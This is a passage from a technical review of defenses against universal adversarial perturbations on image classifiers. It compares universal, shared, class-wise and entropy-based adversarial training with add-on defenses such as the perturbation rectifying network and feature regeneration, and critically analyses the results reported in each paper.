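Zhang and colleagues did not run their attack on adversarially trained networks; all the defenses they tested clean the input. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) included such networks in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, a broad comparison of universal attacks at a budget of 10. They report that convolutional networks trained on max-norm adversarial examples were more robust to various types of universal pattern, which suggests the protection is not specific to stochastic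 PGD.

The results may not extend to every architecture. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and relate them through attention, whereas convolutional networks apply small local filters. Zhang and colleagues used transformers only as undefended networks for computing patterns, and Weng and colleagues' finding concerns convolutional networks, so neither study shows how well an adversarially trained transformer resists universal attacks.

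## Training experiments: hardening a network on universal perturbations

PGD-trained networks resist universal perturbations well, but they lose clean accuracy in exchange for robustness against per-image attacks that a universal attacker cannot carry out. Training on universal perturbations instead should reduce clean accuracy less, but computing time is an obstacle. PGD finds a per-image perturbation in a few steps, whereas a universal perturbation takes many steps over thousands of images and becomes outdated as training changes the weights.

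### Training on stored perturbations

In the paper that introduced universal perturbations, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried the simplest version of this training. They computed ten patterns for VGG-F, a small ImageNet network, and trained it for five more epochs (passes through the training images). Each training image had a 50% chance of receiving one of the ten patterns, chosen at random. They then ran the DeepFool loop again on the fine-tuned network, with a budget of 10. The new pattern had a fooling ratio of 76.2%, down from 93.7% on the original network.

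A second round, with ten new patterns and five more epochs, did not help. The fooling ratio was 80.0%, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2%. Error on clean images also rose slightly. The way Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues scaled the patterns may have weakened the training. Adding every pattern at full strength led to more overfitting, so for each image they scaled the pattern by the smallest factor that changed the label. The network therefore trained on perturbed images that had only just crossed a boundary between labels.

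New patterns kept appearing because a network has far more than ten weak directions. In another experiment, on CaffeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the shortest label-changing perturbation for each of many images and kept the 100 directions that best summarized them. A random combination of those directions, with an ℓ2 size of 2,000, changed nearly 38% of labels on new images, compared with 10% for a completely random pattern of the same size. If VGG-F is similar, an attacker has a large space of damaging patterns to search, and ten training patterns cover little of it. Mummadi and colleagues add that the network probably overfits to a set of patterns that stays fixed while its weights change.

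Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018), in *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, keep every pattern and continue to add new ones. They treat training as a game between a classifier, trained to lower the loss, and a "conman", trained to raise it with one pattern for all images. They use fictitious play, a 1951 algorithm in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past moves. In its exact form, the conman searches for the pattern that does the most damage on average to all earlier networks, and the classifier trains on all earlier patterns. At the end, the defender picks one of the saved networks at random.

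Storing every network takes too much memory, so Pérolat and colleagues train a single one. They alternate between thousands of training steps on everything collected so far and a long run of stochastic PGD that adds one new pattern to the collection. Their formula gives old patterns more weight than new ones. In round n, the j-th pattern has a share of

(1/(j + 1) + 1/(j + 2) + … + 1/n) / (n + 1).

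In the tenth round, the clean images have about 36% of the weight, the oldest pattern 18% and the newest 0.9%. The network therefore adapts slowly to whichever pattern currently fools it best.

Pérolat and colleagues measured accuracy under each newly computed pattern before the network trained on it. They plot accuracies and give no fooling ratios. On CIFAR-100, which has small pictures in 100 classes, accuracy under attack at a budget of 8 nearly matched clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 16, fictitious play did better than PGD adversarial training, which they found gave no robustness.

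That last finding conflicts with the results of Mummadi and colleagues, who trained a CIFAR-10 network on an equal mix of clean images and PGD examples of size 8. The smallest universal perturbation they found that caused 75% errors had a size of 42.3. Pérolat and colleagues attribute the failure of PGD training to their large universal budget, but that budget was 16, well below 42.3. The two groups used different architectures, which may explain some of the disagreement.

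Mummadi and colleagues also repeated both defenses on CIFAR-10, where each was less robust than ordinary PGD adversarial training at equal clean accuracy. Fine-tuning on ten stored patterns took 3,118 seconds per epoch and fictitious play took 3,840, compared with 189 for PGD training. Fictitious play can run faster than this. Mummadi and colleagues ran the slow DeepFool loop over the whole training set in every epoch, whereas Pérolat and colleagues used gradient steps and attacked only once every several thousand training steps. With the settings of Pérolat and colleagues, each attack takes about as much computation as the training between two attacks.

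### Universal adversarial training

Pérolat and colleagues considered computing a new universal perturbation for every batch and dismissed it as unfeasible, since each one takes several orders of magnitude longer than a per-image perturbation. Shafahi and colleagues get around this by never finishing the computation. They keep one perturbation δ throughout training, and update it once per batch while the network trains on it. Their objective is

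min over w of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (1/N) Σ L(w, xᵢ + δ) ],

where w stands for the weights and N is the number of training images. The inner maximum is the universal risk, measured on the training images. For each batch, the trainer takes these steps:

1. Add the current δ to every image and update the weights to lower the average loss.
2. With the new weights, compute the gradient of the average loss on the same batch with respect to δ.
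3. Move every pixel value of δ by ε in the direction that raises the loss, then clip it to the range from −ε to ε.
4. Keep δ for the next batch.

This training takes twice as long as usual because it computes gradients a second time. A one-pass variant computes the gradients for the weights and δ together and updates both at once, so it takes hardly longer than ordinary training.

Because a step of size ε is as large as the budget, a perturbation δ that starts at zero can only contain the values −ε, 0 and +ε. The first step moves each value in δ to +ε or −ε, or leaves it at zero in the rare case that its gradient is exactly zero. From +ε, an upward step is clipped back to +ε and a downward step returns the value to zero. The same reasoning applies from −ε. For example, with ε = 8 and gradient signs +, +, −, −, +, a value goes through 8, 8, 0, −8 and 0.

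Two consecutive steps in the same direction also erase the effect of all earlier steps. After two upward steps, the value is +ε wherever it started between −ε and +ε. Earlier steps still affect the value only where the sign has kept alternating. If the signs were independent coin tosses, the chance of eleven consecutive steps without the same sign twice in a row would be about one in a thousand. So the values of δ probably depend on little more than the last few batches, even though the trainer carries δ through the whole of training. Shafahi and colleagues remark that "mini-batch universal" would be a more accurate name for it.

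Fast changes in δ during training seem to make the network more robust. Shafahi and colleagues also tried updating δ in proportion to the gradient, and with ADAM, an optimizer that scales each update using running averages of past gradients. They measured the strength of each training attack by comparing the network's accuracy just before and after each update. The gap was largest for the full-size sign step and not visible for the proportional update, and networks trained with proportional updates remained relatively vulnerable.

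The table gives their results. They computed a new universal perturbation for each finished network, with budgets of 8 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for AlexNet, an early ImageNet network.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| CIFAR-10, universal with sign step | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-10, universal with ADAM | 94.3% | 91.6% |
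| CIFAR-10, one-pass universal | 93.5% | 86.1% |
| AlexNet, ordinary | 56.4% | 3.9% |
| AlexNet, universal with sign step | 49.5% | 42.0% |
| AlexNet, one-pass universal | 48.4% | 28.3% |

On CIFAR-10, universal training with the sign step lowers clean accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with about 8 for PGD training. The hardened network labels more images correctly overall than an undefended one once about 2% of the images carry a pattern. For the PGD-trained network, that threshold is 9%. The attack on the finished network moved in steps of 1, so it could reach intermediate pixel values that δ never took during training, but it did little damage. The DeepFool loop did even less, leaving accuracy at 93.3%.

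AlexNet loses more clean accuracy from hardening, 6.9 points, and a universal attack lowers its accuracy by another 7.5. Hardening raises its overall accuracy only if more than about 15% of images are attacked.

On CIFAR-10, the one-pass variant matches the PGD-trained network's 86.1% accuracy under attack. Its clean accuracy is 6 points higher, and it needs roughly an eighth of the computation, based on the relative figures that Shafahi and colleagues give. The one-pass variant is less attractive on AlexNet, where it loses about a third of the improvement that the two-pass method achieves and its clean accuracy is a point lower.

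Shafahi and colleagues report that ResNet-101, a much deeper ImageNet network, has 7.23% accuracy under universal attack after ordinary training, and they give a figure of 74.43% after hardening. The second figure is hard to interpret because they do not report the hardened network's clean accuracy separately, and it is not entirely clear from their wording that 74.43% is accuracy under attack. If it is, a deep network loses far less accuracy than AlexNet does, since their undefended ResNet-152 is only 76.8% accurate on clean images.

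### Per-image attacks on universally trained networks

The CIFAR-10 network with 91.8% accuracy under universal attack keeps 17.21% under 20-step per-image PGD at the same budget. The PGD-trained network keeps 45.8%, while networks given ordinary training or single-step adversarial training fall to 0.0%. Shafahi and colleagues were surprised that training on a shared pattern gave any protection against per-image attacks.

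The network trained with ADAM updates has almost the same accuracy under universal attack, 91.6%, but only 2.57% under per-image PGD, so universal robustness alone does not explain the protection. A possible explanation is that the sign step makes δ jump between very different patterns, so the network trains on a wider range of perturbations. Shafahi and colleagues did not test this. More PGD steps or restarts might also lower the 17.21% accuracy further.

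Weaker per-image attacks reduce accuracy less. The single-step fast gradient sign method lowers the universally trained network's accuracy to 37.3%, or to 48.6% if the attacker first takes a random step. Per-image PGD perturbations computed on an ordinarily trained network lower it to 90.0%, and those computed on a PGD-trained network lower it to 70.4%.

Perturbations computed on the universally trained network also transfer well to other networks. They reduce the ordinary network to 22.0% accuracy and the PGD-trained one to 76.3%. Perturbations from every other source network in the comparison lowered accuracy less on both. An attacker without access to a target could therefore benefit from hardening a substitute network first.

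### Shared adversarial training

Mummadi and colleagues modify PGD adversarial training to make its perturbations less specific to individual images. They split each batch into groups of s images, which they call heaps, and use one perturbation for each group. PGD computes this perturbation from the group's average loss, with each image's loss still capped. A batch of 128 with s = 64 has two perturbations, and s = 1 gives ordinary adversarial training. Each attack step needs one gradient per image whatever the group size, so an epoch on CIFAR-10 takes the same 189 seconds.

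Write R(s) for the average loss when each group of s images gets its own worst perturbation, and d for the batch size. Then

adversarial risk = R(1) ≥ R(2) ≥ R(4) ≥ … ≥ R(d) ≥ universal risk.

To see why, split a group of 2s images into two groups of s. The attacker could still use the whole group's worst perturbation on both halves, so choosing one separately for each half cannot lower the loss. The universal attacker comes last in the chain because one perturbation must work on every image. The argument assumes that each larger group is the union of two smaller ones and that PGD finds close to the worst perturbation for every group. Mummadi and colleagues ran four PGD steps per update on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet, so the losses they trained on may have been somewhat below the true R(s).

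Take the theory section's four images again, with scores of +1, +3, −1 and −3, of which only +1 and −1 can change label. Draw two at random and let them share a shift. There are six possible pairs:

| Pair | Largest error rate with a common shift |
|---|---|
| +1 and +3 | 1/2 |
| +1 and −1 | 1/2 |
| +1 and −3 | 1/2 |
| +3 and −1 | 1/2 |
| +3 and −3 | 0 |
| −1 and −3 | 1/2 |

The average is 5/12 (about 0.42), between the adversarial risk of 0.5 and the universal risk of 0.25. Groups of three give 1/3, because each contains at least one of the two vulnerable images but no shift can flip both. A single group of all four images gives 1/4, the universal risk.

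Larger groups therefore bring training closer to the universal risk. In preliminary experiments on CIFAR-10, Mummadi and colleagues found little further gain from group sizes above s = 64. They then compared group sizes of 1, 8 and 64 on CIFAR-10, and of 1 and 32 on the 200-class ImageNet subset, over a range of training budgets. For selected settings with similar clean accuracy, the table again shows the smallest universal budget found to cause 75% errors.

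| Data and training | Clean accuracy | Smallest universal budget found |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 93.25% | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10, groups of 64, training budget 4 | 93.36% | 22.7 |
| CIFAR-10, per-image | 89.70% | 38.1 |
| CIFAR-10, groups of 8 | 90.11% | 36.6 |
| CIFAR-10, groups of 64, training budget 14 | 89.94% | 44.1 |
| ImageNet subset, undefended | 77.57% | 8.4 |
| ImageNet subset, groups of 32, training budget 2 | 77.41% | 14.9 |
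| ImageNet subset, per-image | 71.84% | 23.9 |
| ImageNet subset, groups of 32, training budget 10 | 72.74% | 25.64 |

Training with small budgets raises the perturbation budget an attacker needs by about 50% on CIFAR-10 and nearly 80% on the ImageNet subset, with clean accuracy essentially unchanged. Training that lowers clean accuracy by 3 to 5 points raises the attacker's budget to about three times its original value on both datasets.

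It is less clear how much of this is due to sharing. On CIFAR-10, groups of 8 did no better than per-image training. The budget of 44.1 for groups of 64 is also a favorable result, because three other settings with the same group size and clean accuracy between 90.5% and 91% had budgets of only 36.6 to 39.1. Mummadi and colleagues estimate an advantage of about 5 across all their settings, which is a better guide than any single comparison. On the ImageNet subset, the two methods are about equal near 75% clean accuracy, and the benefit appears at lower clean accuracy. At a budget of 28.9, the network trained on groups of 32 labels 70.0% of clean images correctly, compared with 66.7% for the per-image network.

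Mummadi and colleagues also attacked their CIFAR-10 networks with patterns from the DeepFool loop at a fixed budget of 20. Groups of 64 again gave the best trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, so the benefit is not specific to the stochastic PGD attack.

The largest budgets have little practical meaning, because a pattern that fools the strongest CIFAR-10 networks completely hides the cat in an example image, and a person could not label the picture either. These patterns are structured and even resemble objects, while Shafahi and colleagues found little geometric structure in patterns against their hardened AlexNet. The results probably differ because Shafahi and colleagues fixed the budget at 10, where the attack mostly failed, while Mummadi and colleagues raised the budget until an attack succeeded.

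### The dispute over how to follow a changing network

Shafahi and colleagues object that the other two methods compute a universal perturbation iteratively after every weight update, which slows training and limits the number of updates. This is wrong about fictitious play, which attacks only once every several thousand updates, and partly right about shared adversarial training. With four PGD steps, shared adversarial training needs about five gradient computations per weight update, compared with two for universal adversarial training and one for its one-pass variant. But shared adversarial training takes no longer than ordinary PGD training, and Mummadi and colleagues were able to run it for 65 epochs on CIFAR-10, starting from an ordinarily trained network.

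Mummadi and colleagues raise another doubt about universal adversarial training, which is that the perturbation δ may not keep up with the changing weights because the trainer updates it only once per batch. With a step size of ε, though, δ can change quickly, since any pixel value can go from −ε to +ε in two batches. The more serious concern is that each update uses one gradient from one batch, so δ may be far from the most damaging pattern available.

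Universal adversarial training adds a δ computed from earlier batches to the current batch. The average loss under that one pattern cannot exceed the universal risk, so the method minimizes an underestimate of that risk. A network could therefore do well throughout this training and still be vulnerable to a pattern that δ never came near. Shared adversarial training fits each perturbation to the same images that the network then trains on, so it minimizes an overestimate if PGD works well.

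Attacks on the finished networks suggest that this is a modest problem for the two-pass method. A full search for a new pattern lowers accuracy by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.5 points on AlexNet. The one-pass AlexNet is a better example of what Mummadi and colleagues feared, since its accuracy drops from 48.4% to 28.3%.

Neither group tested the other's method, and the two groups used different networks. Shafahi and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed budget, while Mummadi and colleagues report the budget at a fixed error rate. Their results therefore do not establish which method is more robust at equal clean accuracy.

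### One perturbation per class

A universal pattern lowers accuracy much more on some classes than on others. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, added one with a budget of 8 to CIFAR-10 test images and found that an undefended network's accuracy fell for every class except "bird". When they computed a separate pattern for the images of each class, accuracy fell to around 10% or lower in all ten. They concluded that training with a single pattern gives the network too little training against attacks on some classes.

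Their method keeps one perturbation for each class. The trainer adds to each image the perturbation for its correct label, then computes the gradients for the weights and the perturbations together, as in the one-pass variant above. An attacker could not use class-wise perturbations this way, because choosing the right one requires knowing the correct label. The perturbations serve only to give the network more varied training.

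An attacker with one pattern per class causes at least as much risk as a universal attacker and at most as much as a per-image attacker. The class-wise risk can equal the adversarial risk. In the four-image example, the two positive images can share a downward shift and the two negative images can share an upward shift, which misclassifies the images at +1 and −1 and gives an error rate of 0.5. Class-wise training may therefore require more robustness from a network than defending against universal perturbations does.

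Benz and colleagues compared it with PGD training and with their own implementation of universal adversarial training, since Shafahi and colleagues had not released their code. The results below are for wide residual networks. The last two columns use ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes.

| Training | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: under attack | CIFAR-100: clean | CIFAR-100: under attack | ImageNet-10: clean | ImageNet-10: under attack |
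|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 20.2% | 81.9% | 5.4% | 97.6% | 49.6% |
| PGD | 86.8% | 86.1% | 60.5% | 59.8% | – | – |
| Universal | 94.4% | 89.8% | 76.0% | 71.8% | 89.0% | 81.3% |
| Class-wise | 94.9% | 94.8% | 77.1% | 74.0% | 91.0% | 90.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack lowers the class-wise network's accuracy by only 0.1 points. Its accuracy under attack is 5.0 points higher than that of Benz and colleagues' own universal network, and 3.0 points higher than the 91.8% that Shafahi and colleagues report for theirs. Much of the gain comes from previously weak classes, such as "bird", "cat", "deer" and "dog". On CIFAR-100, the improvement is smaller, at 2.2 points, and clean accuracy is still almost 5 points below that of ordinary training.

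These figures are more trustworthy if Benz and colleagues computed a new pattern for each hardened network, which seems likely, although they do not say so outright. They show class-wise patterns computed on a hardened network, and their universal network's 4.6-point loss on CIFAR-10 would be surprisingly large if the pattern came from an undefended network. The attack may still have been fairly weak on the ImageNet classes, where the undefended network kept almost half its accuracy.

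A new pattern also matters here because every image of a cat carries the "cat" pattern during training, so the network could in principle learn to recognize the pattern instead of the cat. The trainer changes the patterns to raise the loss, which works against this shortcut. The network's high accuracy on clean images, which carry no pattern, suggests that it did not depend on the patterns.

Benz and colleagues tested class-wise training on no more than 100 classes, and it may be harder to apply to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. With batches of 256 images, a given class appears on average about once every four batches. The trainer would then update each class's pattern rarely, and usually from a single image, so the patterns might fit individual images rather than whole classes.

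### Democratic Training

In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) repair a trained network without computing any universal perturbations. They focus on targeted patterns, which push images toward a class the attacker has chosen, and first examine how these patterns affect the network's internal layers.

They convert the activations of a layer into positive shares p that sum to 1, then calculate the entropy

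H = −Σ p log p.

Entropy is high when many neurons have similar shares and low when a few dominate. With four neurons, equal shares give an entropy of 1.39, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17. Sun and colleagues found that clean images and images carrying a universal pattern had similar entropy in early layers. In deep layers, the perturbed images had clearly lower entropy, close to that of the pattern on its own. They infer that a few strong features from the pattern dominate the prediction. The method's name refers to giving the other features more influence.

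For each batch of clean images, the trainer takes several gradient steps that change the pixels, within a budget, to lower the entropy of a deep layer. The network then trains on both the clean and the low-entropy images with their correct labels. This is a form of adversarial training in which each image gets its own perturbation and the attack lowers entropy instead of raising the loss. The repair used at most 5% of the training set and averaged 19 minutes per network on a single graphics card.

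Across seven networks, the repair cut the share of images that the patterns pushed into the target class from 79.4% to 2.8%. It raised accuracy under attack from 12.6% to 69.3% and lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points. It worked about as well against patterns from four other algorithms, including one that puts a small visible patch on the image, with accuracy under each attack averaging between 66% and 73%.

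Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned six networks with other methods, using the same number of clean images for the first three:

| Fine-tuning method | Accuracy under attack | Images pushed into target class | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted per-image PGD | 29.5% | 45.5% | −16.8 points |
| Per-image PGD, aimed at the attacker's class | 46.4% | 16.7% | −10.4 points |
| Ten stored universal patterns | 47.6% | 22.3% | 0.0 points |
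| TRADES | 81.6% | 2.2% | −11.0 points |

Ordinary PGD training does much worse here than in the experiments of Mummadi and colleagues, probably because it had so few images to train on. Stored patterns again give only partial protection, even though the trainer knew which class the attacker would target. TRADES, an established form of per-image adversarial training, gives higher accuracy under attack than Democratic Training but lowers clean accuracy far more.

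For these results, Sun and colleagues computed eight universal patterns on each original network and measured the effect of the same patterns before and after the repair. An attacker who computed a new pattern on the repaired network might find one that misleads it without lowering the entropy as much. The 2.8% and 69.3% are therefore not comparable with the accuracies that Shafahi and colleagues measured by running a new attack on each hardened network.

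## Fixed-perturbation tests: networks that clean the input or repair features

Add-on defenses don't retrain the classifier. They either put a second network in front of it to clean the image or insert small units that correct its internal features. They suit a classifier already in service and should reduce clean accuracy only slightly. As with Democratic Training, most of the evidence for these defenses comes from fixed-perturbation tests.

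### A network that cleans the image

Akhtar and colleagues call their cleaning network a perturbation rectifying network, or PRN. It takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and passes an image of the same size to the classifier. A first convolution layer turns the three color channels into 64 feature maps. Five residual blocks follow, each of which computes a correction with two convolution layers and adds it to the block's input. Two more convolution layers reduce the 64 maps to 16 and then to the three color channels of the output image.

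This design has only about 380,000 weights, but it works at full resolution throughout, so it applies them at all 50,176 pixel positions and needs about 19 billion multiplications per image.

To train the PRN, Akhtar and colleagues connect it to the classifier and feed clean and perturbed images through both. The target is the label that the classifier alone gives the clean version of each image, even if that label is wrong. The gradient of the loss passes back through the classifier, but the classifier's weights are frozen, so only the PRN's weights change. Since the loss doesn't compare pixels, the cleaned image need not look like the original, as long as the classifier gives it the same label.

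The training data includes clean images so that the PRN learns not to change their labels. It mostly succeeds, but unnecessary cleaning sometimes lowers accuracy by 1% to 2%. A separate detector therefore determines whether the classifier receives the cleaned image or the original.

### Making training patterns from other patterns

The DeepFool loop is slow, and Akhtar and colleagues considered it infeasible to compute more than about 100 patterns for a network. They had 20 training patterns for each norm and used them to build 230 more. For the max-norm budget of 10, the recipe is a random walk:

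1. Scale each stored pattern to an ℓ2 length of 1.
2. Start from a pattern of zeros.
3. Pick a stored pattern at random, multiply it by a random number between 0 and 10, and add it.
4. Repeat step 3 until the largest pixel change reaches 10.
5. Keep the result if its ℓ2 length is at least the average length of the original patterns. Otherwise, discard it and start again.

For the ℓ2 norm, the walk ends when the length reaches 2,000. The method sums known perturbations, so the result stays within the directions they span. It therefore relies on the finding that many images are vulnerable to perturbations in the same directions. The synthetic patterns fooled the classifiers somewhat less often than the originals, but training with them converged sooner and produced a better PRN.

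They do not add much variety, though. Akhtar and colleagues show two examples alongside the stored patterns they most resemble. The normalized dot product, which is 1 for two patterns pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.71 for the ℓ2 example and 0.83 for the max-norm example. The researchers allowed no value above 0.15 between any two original patterns.

The training set had five crops from each of 40,000 ImageNet images, with a pattern added to about half of the crops. The test set had 10,000 other images, about half of them carrying one of the five held-out patterns. Every pattern had a fooling ratio of at least 80% on the undefended network.

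The main measure is the defense rate, which is restoration accuracy with the detector in use. The table gives this rate for all test images and, separately, for those the classifier labels correctly when clean. In each case, the PRN was trained on perturbations of the same norm as those in the test.

| Network | ℓ2: all images | ℓ2: correct when clean | Max-norm: all images | Max-norm: correct when clean |
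|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 97.4% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 93.7% |
| CaffeNet | 96.4% | 93.6% | 95.2% | 92.5% |
| VGG-F | 95.5% | 91.4% | 92.2% | 87.9% |

Akhtar and colleagues report their highest defense rate, 97.5%, for GoogLeNet against ℓ2 patterns, using a PRN trained on max-norm patterns. This is only a mild test of generalization, because both sets of patterns came from the DeepFool loop. GoogLeNet's max-norm patterns also had an average ℓ2 length of about 2,400, so the PRN had trained on longer perturbations than those in the test.

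If no clean image changes label, VGG-F's 87.9% means that 75.8% of the perturbed images keep their correct label. Even with the PRN and the detector, the attacker's pattern then makes VGG-F misclassify roughly one in four of the images it would otherwise get right.

### Repairing the most vulnerable features

Borkar and colleagues leave the pixels alone and repair features inside the classifier, a method they call selective feature regeneration. A convolution layer consists of filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the layer's input. At each position, a filter multiplies the values beneath it by its weights and sums the products, and the sums form that filter's activation map. If a perturbation r changes the layer's input, the resulting change e in the activation map satisfies

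max |e| ≤ (sum of |w|) · max |r|,

where w stands for the filter's weights. To see why, note that the change at any one position is the sum of each weight times the perturbation value beneath it. No single product can exceed |w| · max |r| in size, so the total cannot exceed the sum of those limits.

For example, if a filter has weights 0.5, −0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, their absolute values add up to 1.5. A pattern with a budget of 10 can change the filter's output by at most 15, and does so where its values under the filter are 10, −10, 10 and 10. For a filter with four weights of 0.1, the limit is 4. Borkar and colleagues rank the filters in each layer by this sum and treat those with the largest sums as the most vulnerable.

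Experiments support the ranking: in the first layers of CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, the measured noise followed it well. The bound alone doesn't justify the ranking, because a filter with large weights also responds more strongly to the picture itself. Multiplying all the filter's weights by ten, for example, would multiply both the signal and the noise by ten.

Borkar and colleagues also removed the noise from the top-ranked half of the first-layer filters, on 1,000 perturbed training images. CaffeNet's accuracy rose from 10% to 56%, compared with 58% on the clean images. GoogLeNet's rose from 25% to 68% and VGG-16's from 25% to 67%, each within two points of its clean accuracy. This shows that repairing half of a layer could be enough, although a defender cannot do it directly without knowing what the activations would be without the perturbation.

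The defense tries to estimate those missing activations. In each chosen layer, a small residual block of four convolution layers takes the activation maps of the top-ranked half of the filters and outputs repaired versions, while the other half pass through unchanged. Borkar and colleagues add at most six of these blocks to a network. GoogLeNet reached a restoration accuracy of 97% with only two. VGG-16 reached 91% with two and 96.2% with six, and its accuracy fell slightly when more were added.

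As with the PRN, the classifier's weights stay frozen during training, and the images are a mix of clean and perturbed ones. But the target is the correct label rather than the classifier's own prediction, and the units train on the whole ImageNet training set for four epochs.

They also train on 2,000 synthetic patterns, built from 25 originals with a different recipe. Starting from zero, the current pattern v is repeatedly mixed with a randomly chosen original u:

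v ← αu + (1 − α)v,

where α is a new random number between 0 and 1 each time. A weighted average of two patterns within ±10 is also within ±10, so the result always respects the max-norm budget. The mixing stops once v is longer, in ℓ2, than the shortest original.

This stopping rule limits the variety of the 2,000 patterns, because an average of nearly unrelated patterns is shorter than the originals. If two patterns at right angles both have length 2,850, an even mix has length 2,015 and a mix of 95% and 5% has length 2,711. If the shortest original has length 2,700, only the second mix passes the rule. Unless the originals differ greatly in length, most of the synthetic patterns must be close copies of a single original.

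Borkar and colleagues tested the defense with five DeepFool-loop patterns per network, at a max-norm budget of 10. They report accuracy on perturbed images directly. The last column of the table gives the clean accuracy calculated from that figure and the restoration accuracy, assuming that both measures come from comparable images.

| Network | Clean, undefended | Under attack, undefended | Under attack, regeneration | Restoration accuracy | Implied clean accuracy, regeneration |
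|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 56.4% | 10.9% | 54.2% | 0.976 | 55.9% |
| VGG-F | 58.4% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 0.967 | 57.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 68.6% | 26.0% | 65.3% | 0.970 | 67.8% |
| VGG-16 | 68.4% | 24.0% | 65.5% | 0.963 | 66.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 27.0% | 76.1% | 0.982 | 79.1% |

Against these stored patterns, regeneration brings accuracy to within about 2 to 3.5 points of the undefended network's clean accuracy. Accuracy on clean images appears to drop by about two points for VGG-16 and less than one for the others.

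### Larger budgets and unfamiliar attacks

Both defenses trained on DeepFool-loop patterns of a fixed size. Borkar and colleagues tested them against stored patterns that were larger or came from another algorithm. They also tested pixel deflection, a defense that doesn't train on universal patterns. It randomly moves pixel values within small neighborhoods and then removes fine noise with a wavelet filter.

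On CaffeNet, the PRN's restoration accuracy falls from 0.936 at a budget of 10 to 0.603 at a budget of 15. Assuming that clean images lose nothing, accuracy on perturbed images at a budget of 10 is

(2 × 0.936 − 1) × 56.4% ≈ 49%,

and the same calculation for a budget of 15 gives about 12%. The next table converts the other restoration accuracies in the same way. If a defense does lower clean accuracy, its true accuracy on perturbed images is higher than shown by the same number of points.

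| Budget | No defense | PRN | Pixel deflection | Feature regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.8% | 49.2% | 42.1% | 53.7% |
| 15 | 4.9% | 11.6% | 13.1% | 51.0% |
| 20 | 2.8% | 6.2% | 5.5% | 44.7% |
| 25 | 2.1% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 39.9% |

A 50% increase in the size of the pattern therefore removes most of the PRN's benefit. Pixel deflection collapses in the same way without having trained on any patterns, so overfitting to patterns of size 10 may not be the cause. Feature regeneration also trained only at size 10 but holds up far better, with a restoration accuracy of 0.854 at size 25, where a person can see the pattern.

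Borkar and colleagues used six other algorithms as unfamiliar attacks, at a budget of 10. Weng and colleagues describe how most of them work. Fast Feature Fool uses no images and searches for a pattern that, by itself, strongly activates every convolution layer. The attack from *Generalizable Data-free Objective* builds on this and can also use statistics of the training data. Singular Fool finds the direction that most changes the output of one hidden layer. NAG and GAP each train a generator network that outputs patterns, and NAG also rewards the generator for varied patterns. The sixth is stochastic PGD.

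| Network and attack | No defense | PRN | Pixel deflection | Feature regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet, Fast Feature Fool | 16.4% | 25.8% | 39.1% | 49.7% |
| CaffeNet, NAG | 19.2% | 18.0% | 30.1% | 38.4% |
| CaffeNet, Singular Fool | 35.5% | 26.2% | 41.8% | 46.7% |
| ResNet-152, GAP | 22.1% | 43.3% | 44.9% | 66.7% |
| ResNet-152, data-free objective | 35.7% | 43.8% | 48.5% | 65.4% |
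| ResNet-152, stochastic PGD | 27.0% | 51.0% | 61.6% | 75.2% |

These are again accuracies on perturbed images, converted from restoration accuracies. Against Singular Fool, CaffeNet's accuracy is about nine points lower with the PRN than with no defense. The PRN lowers accuracy on clean images by only a point or two, so most of the extra damage must be on the perturbed ones. Pixel deflection beats the PRN against all six attacks, in line with the earlier result from *Generalizable Data-free Objective*. The PRN seems to have learned largely how to undo the output of one algorithm.

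Feature regeneration gives the best accuracy in every row, with restoration accuracies from 0.840 to 0.976. It is less effective against some patterns it wasn't trained on. With this defense, CaffeNet is 18 points below its clean accuracy under NAG, and about 2 points below it under the kind of pattern used in training.

The results for another cleaning network, the high-level guided denoiser, depended heavily on the attack used to test it. The denoiser trains on per-image attacks to make the classifier's deep features for the denoised image match those for the clean image. On ResNet-152, its restoration accuracy was 0.932 under stochastic PGD but only 0.663 under GAP, where the undefended network scored 0.640.

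The comparison between the PRN and feature regeneration is not quite even. For CaffeNet, VGG-F and GoogLeNet at a budget of 10, the PRN scores that Borkar and colleagues list exactly match those that Akhtar and colleagues published, so they were probably not measured on the same patterns as the other defenses. That PRN was trained on 40,000 pictures and 250 patterns, while the regeneration units were trained on all of ImageNet and 2,000 patterns. Some of feature regeneration's advantage may come from the training data rather than from working on features.

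The PRN also did much worse on two networks that Akhtar and colleagues had not tried. Its restoration accuracy was 0.834 on ResNet-152 and 0.690 on VGG-16, where the undefended network scores 0.681. Borkar and colleagues used publicly released defense models for some of their tests, so the PRN tested on these two networks may have been trained for a different classifier. But the PRN did better than regeneration on GoogLeNet, scoring 0.971 against 0.912, when the defenses were trained on max-norm patterns and tested on ℓ2 patterns.

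### Compression and diffusion

JPEG compression is the simplest cleaning step, and most image pipelines can already do it. It splits the image into small blocks, expresses each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. Coarse rounding removes faint detail, which may include the perturbation.

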